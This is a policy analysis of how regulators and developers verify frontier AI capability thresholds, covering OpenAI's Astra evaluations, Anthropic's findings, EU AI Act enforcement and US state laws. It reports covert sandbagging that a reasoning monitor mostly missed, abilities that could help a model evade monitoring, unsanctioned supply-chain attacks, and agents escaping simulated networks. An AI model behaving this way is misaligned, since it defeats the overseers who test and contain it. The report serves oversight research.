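For three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the tacit knowledge test, it is the score from answering every question with the experts' most common choice.

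The last column counts every question Astra refused to answer as correct, on the assumption that it might have known the answer. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers out of 60, plus 16 refusals, so it is well below the threshold if refusals are not counted as correct and well above it if they are. OpenAI used the higher score and counted the threshold as crossed on three of the four tests. It is considering retiring two of those three because models may now be too good at them for the scores to be informative.

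A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology if it can help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological weapon without human involvement. OpenAI relied on four prediction tasks to decide that Astra hadn't reached this threshold.

| Task | Indicative threshold | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how well altered virus shells assemble | 0.600 or higher | 0.528 |
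| Predict how mutations change a human protein | 0.60 or higher | 0.40 |
| Predict which cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 or higher | 0.45 |
| Predict mutations in an evolving virus | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

Astra scored far below most of these thresholds, but the thresholds are tentative. Three of the four tests are new, and OpenAI based their thresholds on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the last one. OpenAI says the thresholds were difficult to set and expects to change them. The tasks also cover only part of the definition. They measure skill at biological prediction, and none requires a model to operate laboratory equipment, although a model that could do the full job with connected equipment would count as Critical.

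OpenAI treats every test score as a lower bound on a model's capability, because better elicitation might raise the score. A score above the threshold therefore shows that the model crossed it, but a score below it isn't enough to establish a finding of "not reached". The developer still has to judge whether it tried hard enough to elicit the capability.

OpenAI's own research adds to that doubt. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong, although it caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably." OpenAI doesn't claim that Astra sandbagged in the biology tests, but a regulator relying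 on the negative finding would want to know that the developer had no dependable way to detect covert sandbagging.

The finding on AI self-improvement is harder still to check. OpenAI defines a model as High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI's tests included 41 real bugs from its own experiments that had taken researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, equivalent to solving 32 of them, which OpenAI reports is below its indicative threshold. But the definition concerns how much faster a whole company works, which only OpenAI can observe and which debugging tasks measure indirectly at best.

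### Anthropic's findings on weapons and research speed

In the system cards for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the models had reached CB-1, the lower of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which covers novel weapons. It also found no sustained twofold acceleration of its own AI research.

In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed it below the higher threshold, CB-2. These two judgments are compatible if the help falls short of what a novel weapon requires. Nobody can safely test that by having a team try to build one, so experts have to estimate how much the model would contribute. Experts could reasonably disagree about that estimate, and outsiders would struggle to challenge it without access to the unrestricted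 model.

To judge whether research is moving twice as fast, Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have moved without Claude. It has no comparable company working without Claude to measure itself against, so the research threshold is hard to apply, even though its number makes it seem more precise than "many hardened systems".

Anthropic does publish a related figure, its R&D Automation Index. By that measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings, which may be too generous because automated graders often overrate models from their own family. Outsiders can't repeat the ratings without access to the work being rated.

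Even a perfectly accurate index wouldn't show whether the threshold had been crossed. If 26% of the work had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, the total would have taken 74% of the original time, a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Doubling the speed would require half the work to take no time. This crude calculation is consistent with Anthropic's finding that research hadn't doubled in speed. But Claude presumably also speeds up work that humans lead, which the index wouldn't count. Some of the work Claude leads may also be work that nobody would otherwise have done, which would make the index overstate the effect.

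### What outside testers were allowed to see

OpenAI gave some outside testers much more access than the public gets. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received pre-release versions of Astra, including one trained not to refuse biology questions, and tested the model's abilities with the safety filters off. Astra got the highest virology score SecureBio had seen, but did worse than Sol on another of its tests. One of Astra's answers was also the first to earn full marks on a test of evading the screening meant to catch dangerous genetic orders, though SecureBio's experts doubted the method would be efficient or reliable in practice. OpenAI's account includes scores and observations, but no verdict from SecureBio on whether Astra had reached Critical.

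The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether developers could still monitor Astra by reading its reasoning, which matters for the safeguards OpenAI relied on when it released the model. AISI found that Astra could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning, compared with under four minutes for Sol. Astra also followed instructions about what to put in its written reasoning 93% of the time, up from 48%. Both abilities could help a model evade a monitor.

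AISI qualified its findings. It had limited time and couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent, and it didn't test whether the model would actually evade monitoring. In long cyber simulations, OpenAI's interface also failed to supply up to 80% of the reasoning summaries AISI wanted to use. To its credit, OpenAI published these limitations in its system card, but it released the model without the missing tests.

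A later AISI test produced less favourable results for Astra than OpenAI's own test. Before the release, OpenAI reported that Astra never tried to attack off-limits systems in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, while Sol tried in 56% of tests. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that the real target depends on. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

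AISI's result shows that an outsider using its own test can rank two models in the opposite order from the developer. It doesn't show that OpenAI's figures were wrong, because the scenarios were different. OpenAI had already softened its presentation on 9 September by adding a note to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Deeper access also carries risks. In a test of Sol and another company's model, AISI turned on live internet access and disabled Sol's cyber filters to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack, and OpenAI says two involved Sol. In October, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during the incident. A government that wants to verify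 dangerous capabilities therefore needs secure facilities as well as the developer's permission.

AISI's other work suggests that short outside tests will tend to miss dangerous capabilities. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, and it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A visiting tester with a few weeks and a fixed budget can confirm that a model is dangerous if they happen to see the danger. To support a finding that the model isn't dangerous, they would need time to try many approaches and access to the developer's internal results. An evaluator embedded in the company might get both.

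### Changing the rules afterwards

A developer can also rewrite its own threshold, or change what happens when a model crosses it. Anthropic changed what happens in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it made the change to avoid slowing its development. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

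A serious argument for this is that if a careful company pauses while a careless one carries on, the careful company may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But the old promise depended on the state of Anthropic's safeguards, and the new one also depends on Anthropic's estimate of how far ahead it is. That estimate is a commercial judgement about rivals' unreleased models, and outsiders have even less chance of checking it than a test score.

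OpenAI's framework has a clause based on the same worry, which lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions narrow the exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

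OpenAI has also changed the thresholds. Its 2025 framework removed the "low" and "medium" levels and stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical. The company was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by essentially the 2025 definition.

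That was probably better than switching definitions in the middle of an assessment. The experience with Astra should also help OpenAI write a clearer definition of Critical that indicates how many systems count as "many". But OpenAI will have private knowledge of what its next models can do when it writes the definition, and could set the new threshold just above that level.

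## The EU AI Act and the Commission's power to test models

The EU AI Act sets a threshold that OpenAI and Anthropic can't rewrite, unlike the thresholds they set themselves. The Act also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, test a model itself when it doubts the developer's account. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't cover the United States or China, found that the EU was the only jurisdiction in its sample that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

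### How a model comes under the strictest rules

The Act reserves its strictest rules on general-purpose AI for models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from very high capabilities. Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The judgement should rest on suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, but the article names no benchmark and sets no score. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

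Under the Act, a model therefore meets the capability threshold if it does at least as well as the best existing models, whatever those can do. OpenAI's thresholds instead describe what a model must be able to do.

Running that comparison for every new model would be slow and open to dispute, so Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition, or after the developer learns that it will. Recital 112 explains that developers plan large training runs and reserve compute in advance, so they can often notify the Commission before the model exists.

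A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can still have high-impact capabilities, and its developer would still have to notify the Commission. But the developer would learn this only by comparing its model with the leading ones, and the duty to evaluate begins after a model enters the systemic-risk class. The Act therefore does little to reduce the incentive not to test models below the compute threshold.

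The Commission can close some of this gap by designating a model itself. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, a group of 60 outside experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, and the compute. Later items cover test results and the number of users. The Commission has also said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A developer that has new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed.

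### What a developer would have to prove

The presumption means the Commission needs only the compute figure to classify a model. Otherwise, it would have to show that the model matches the frontier, which would require access to the model and a defensible set of tests. The developer may respond with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it must reject them and the model stays in the class, so an inconclusive test counts against the developer.

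According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects a rebuttal to rely on the model's capabilities. Since the definition is comparative, the evidence would have to be comparative too. Imagine that a leading model solves 60 of 100 tasks and the developer's model solves 50. The 95% interval for the difference between their true success rates is:

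(0.60 − 0.50) ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) = 0.10 ± 0.14

The developer's model could be 24 points behind or 4 points ahead, so the test doesn't rule out a match. With 400 tasks and the same success rates, the margin of error shrinks to about 7 points, and the developer could show that a gap exists. It would still have to persuade the Commission that a gap somewhere between 3 and 17 points is large enough, because the Act doesn't specify how far behind the frontier a model must be.

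The developer would also have an incentive to compare its weakest result with its rival's best. A model that scored 60% on ARC-AGI-3 would nearly match GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness but fall far behind its 99.9% in the other harness. A credible rebuttal would therefore use the same harness, budget and number of attempts for both models, and show that the developer had tried hard to raise its own model's score. It would have to cover several kinds of danger, since a model that is mediocre overall may still be excellent at finding software flaws. It should also explain why so much compute produced a weak model. A failed training run would be a plausible reason, and the developer's logs could support it.

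Few leading developers are likely to attempt the rebuttal. A company that markets its model as state of the art would find it awkward to tell the Commission that the model is well behind, and its launch announcement would be evidence against that claim. The rebuttal is more useful to a smaller company that used a lot of compute inefficiently.

### The developer tests first

Once a model is in the class, Article 55 of the Act returns the job of measuring it to the developer. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack.

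The article doesn't set a capability level above which a developer may not release a model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, went further than the Act. According to cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. Her view is understandable, but if a regulator blocks a product because its developer warned about it, other companies have a reason to issue milder warnings.

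The details of testing are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes it as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign when the Code came out, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

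The safety chapter addresses several weaknesses in developer-run tests. Signatories commit to rigorous evaluations that measure what they are meant to measure, bear on real use, and can be reproduced by others. Their elicitation must be at least state of the art. It should match what a relevant attacker could manage and use the tools and supporting software that customers are expected to have. It must also reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. Under these requirements, OpenAI couldn't easily justify relying on Astra's Standard harness score alone. But the state of the art changes over time and is largely set by developers, and the Code still lets each company define its own capability levels and decide what risk is acceptable at each.

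Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed. It can also skip outside testing if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is reasonable while there are few good evaluators. The first is more troubling, because an outside test might be the only way to discover that the new model is less safe than the developer believed.

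ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen has called the use of outside experts for very capable models an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires evaluation but doesn't specify who must do it, and the explicit commitment to using outsiders is in the Code. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

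### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if those discussions aren't enough.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn the developer about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could ask for test logs, training records or the date a developer finalized its decision rule.

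If the developer's answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. For such an investigation, it does not first have to show that the developer's answers were insufficient. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluations.

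In July 2026 the European Commission set out how this would work in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can demand access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the source code, and the computers that host the model. It can ask for any level of access the developer gives its employees. It can set minimum speeds so that a developer can't frustrate a long test by serving the model slowly. The developer must also remove constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, which could include filters that make a capable model refuse to answer.

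The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of its tests. A developer that could read the evaluators' prompts might train its next model on them, or prepare a rebuttal before the evaluators had finished. This is much more access than most outside testers have had, and in principle it would let the Commission attempt stronger elicitation than the developer did.

Finding suitable experts may be harder. The Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify them, but the organisations with the most experience tend to have them. Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI. It also partnered with Anthropic on the cyber tests in which Claude broke into three organisations, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe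 va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). The Commission can choose members of its scientific panel directly. This avoids a long selection process, but someone would still have to build the tests.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, or to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also ask for safeguards if its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

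These are formally requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring them. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access or supplies misleading information. The power to fine developers for misleading information may be the most useful part of the system for verification, because the Commission can punish a false test report without proving what the model can do.

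The procedure also protects developers. A developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally examine the Commission's file. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These protections are sensible when hundreds of millions of euros may depend on a disputed measurement, but they take time, and OpenAI released Astra four weeks after first expressing doubts about it publicly.

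In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* finding that the developer broke the rules. A high capability score alone wouldn't support that finding if the developer had tested the model properly and reported the result.

### The first four months

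The Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026, just after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became public. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents beforehand, according to an official quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and how developers monitor models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data.

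Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that more than thirty companies had received requests, and that the Commission wouldn't name them. Mondaq gives that figure for the copyright requests alone, so it isn't clear how many developers had to answer questions about safety. By October the Commission had confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient.

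The Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had learned about some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Fines for misleading answers don't help much when companies lack that information.

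The replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. The Commission was quick to use the first of its formal powers, requesting information, but it hasn't yet shown that it can measure a model.

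The Commission may also have to defend its right to investigate. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover a model that escapes during testing. A Commission official responded in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission won't apply the rules during the testing phase, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

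That answer gives the Commission a basis for acting on these incidents, but it would be a poor general rule for capability thresholds. A developer could use a very capable model internally for months while the Commission waited for an accident or a launch before acting. A stronger argument is that Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, and that Article 52 requires notification as soon as a developer knows its model will meet the condition. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts reject that reading, the Commission's access rights might begin only when the model goes on sale.

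### Checking the reported compute

The presumption is only as reliable as the compute figure, which the developer supplies. Ansari assesses several ways to check that figure. Regulators could already use cloud companies' billing records, but these don't cover a developer's own data centres, and nobody routinely adds up the records when a customer splits its training among several providers.

Even complete records leave some doubt. Take a developer that rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, each rated at 10^15 operations per second. At full speed they would perform:

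10,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 operations

Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 45% of their rated speed, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25 operations and the presumption would apply, but at 35% the total would be 0.9 × 10^25 and it wouldn't. The computing bill is the same in both cases, so the Commission would need the developer's logs to determine which figure is right.

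Other evidence can help expose an undeclared run. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster of chips, but they can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but the counters are for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. Chips with tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. They could eventually provide attestation, a signed hardware record of what ran.

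These weaknesses matter less for the largest developers. A company whose training run used twenty times the threshold would have to hide 95% of its compute to escape the presumption, and many employees and suppliers would know. Misreporting is a more realistic danger for runs near 10^25 floating-point operations, where a small change in the estimate can decide whether the presumption applies.

A capable model can also fall below the threshold when its developer reports compute accurately. Article 51 counts cumulative training compute, and later training that uses little compute barely changes the total. If such training improved a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations as much as a fivefold increase in compute would have, the model would perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25 operations but remain below the threshold. Ansari also mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller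 model on a larger one's answers. A better harness can improve performance without adding any training compute. Virkkunen answered, according to Arab48, that the Act covers the whole life of a model and that the Commission can draw on its scientific panel. The Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold, but it must first identify the model.

### A moving frontier and a fixed number

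The Act's compute threshold has stayed at 10^25 floating-point operations while, by Ansari's account, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months. At that rate, training compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, so the threshold covers a growing number of models that are far behind the frontier. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26, the figure that some American state laws use, and to review it periodically. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary but gives no formula or timetable.

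A low compute threshold makes more developers test their models, but it also forces companies with ordinary models to comply with the strictest rules or go through the rebuttal procedure. That procedure will get easier over time, because the most advanced models, with which these companies must compare their own, keep improving.

The European Commission associates systemic risk with the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or with others that have an equivalent impact. This relative definition doesn't become obsolete as models improve, but its main danger is that it could stop covering a model that is still dangerous. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon might be well below the frontier after two years and remain just as useful to the amateur. The Commission could continue to classify it as a systemic risk because of its impact, but a fixed description of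 the dangerous skill would cover it more directly.

Critics worry more about whether the Commission will check anything. Uuk summarises an open letter from The Future Society, two other non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, and to move from requests to evaluations and, if needed, to fines and removal from the market. The July regulation supplies most of the legal powers for this, but not the staff, secure facilities or ready-made tests that an evaluation would need.

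Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. That gives the Commission a reason to start with the cases that are easiest to prove. It could fine a developer for withholding documents and defend the fine without measuring anything. If it decided that a model matches the frontier, it would have to defend every harness, task and attempt behind the comparison.

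## State laws that hold developers to thresholds they wrote themselves

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires large AI developers to publish their own capability thresholds and penalises them for departing from what they published. None of the three laws sets a level of capability, so a state enforcer has to work out what the developer promised and whether it kept the promise. The enforcer doesn't have to compare the model with its rivals, which the European Commission may have to do.

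### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The act (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) has two coverage thresholds. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the act's duties apply to large frontier developers.

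A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", the safeguards it applies as a result, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risks from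 information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

This definition describes a harm, and the developer decides which score on which test would indicate it. SB 53 makes that decision enforceable, because a developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the law. For example, a company that promises extra security for any model that solves half of a set of laboratory problems must provide it at that score, while a rival that sets the figure at 90% doesn't have to act until a model reaches 90%.

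Developers can also change their thresholds. SB 53 requires them to review their frameworks every year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It sets no standard for the justification. The 30-day window may also let a developer raise a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the new threshold weeks later. An attorney general could respond that the published framework binds the developer until it publishes a replacement. That is probably the better reading, but the act doesn't say so explicitly.

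When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report. Because the act requires only summaries, a developer can leave out the harness, the prompts and the number of attempts. It may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the redacted information for five years.

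Models that a company uses only internally don't need a transparency report. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large frontier developers from making such statements about following their frameworks. It exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

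Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The act doesn't authorise an order to withdraw a model. Its penalty section applies only to large developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists amendments that weakened the bill by adding the good-faith exception, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, and limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

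### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Both states copied most of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk, coverage thresholds and false-statement rule.

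| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Content of the framework | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each subject | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
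| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Its own whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |

Only California's law was in force during 2026, so no other state could have brought a case under these acts by December.

New York's most important addition is a regulator. The amended act (New York State Senate, 2026) creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers pay its costs. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement that identifies its owners and contacts. The office can write rules, and it may consider requiring developers to report or publish more than the act requires. It could use this power to ask for details of elicitation that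 SB 53 lets a developer omit.

Illinois requires an audit, which advocates had failed to get in the two earlier laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

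Illinois requires a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer met the act's requirements and followed its own framework. It doesn't require an adequacy assessment, which would check whether the framework reduces risk enough. An auditor could therefore find that a developer fully complied with a framework whose thresholds are far too high. But the audit covers the whole section of the act that contains the framework duties, and that section also includes the false-statement rule. An auditor who reads the section literally would have to consider whether the developer's published claims about risk were misleading, which would be hard without examining the tests.

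The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. The state also receives a redacted copy, so the attorney general may need to take further legal steps to see the most useful pages. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws set a common standard. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. The second description fits the threshold provisions better, since their wording is almost the same in all three laws. A federal law could still override the state laws.

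### California's two laws for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills about AI assessors. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows the state to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write application requirements, designation criteria, and procedures for deciding whether to suspend or remove an IVO. Applicants must name the benchmarks and methods they propose to use.

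SB 813 explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire an independent verification organization or undergo an audit, and a press release on the California State Senate site calls it a voluntary framework. An earlier version, described in another California State Assembly analysis, would have set up a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, but the final law has no commission. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

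AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, unregistered auditors may not offer, sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the state can remove them from the registry for violations.

These duties bind auditors, and no developer's duty under SB 53 depends on either law. A California developer can ignore both laws by not commissioning an audit. The laws would matter much more if California adopted Illinois's audit requirement, because the state would already have a way to identify competent auditors. Licensed verifiers are also central to a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act.

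### Proving that a weak test misled the public

A made-up case shows how an attorney general might use SB 53. A developer with $20 billion in revenue promises strict safeguards for any model that solves at least half of 200 laboratory troubleshooting problems, "tested with the tools and effort a capable attacker would use". When it releases a new model, it reports a score of 41% and states that the model is below its biological threshold. Its evaluators had tested a version that refused some questions, given it no search tools, and allowed one attempt per problem. Three weeks earlier, another team in the company had removed the refusals and turned on search, and the model had solved 58%. Both teams used the same problems, so the choice of problems can't explain the gap.

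The attorney general could compare the test the developer ran with its promise about a capable attacker's tools and effort, and claim that the developer broke its own framework. Good faith is no defence to this claim, because the good-faith exception covers only statements. An honest mistake would still be a violation, although a court might impose a smaller penalty.

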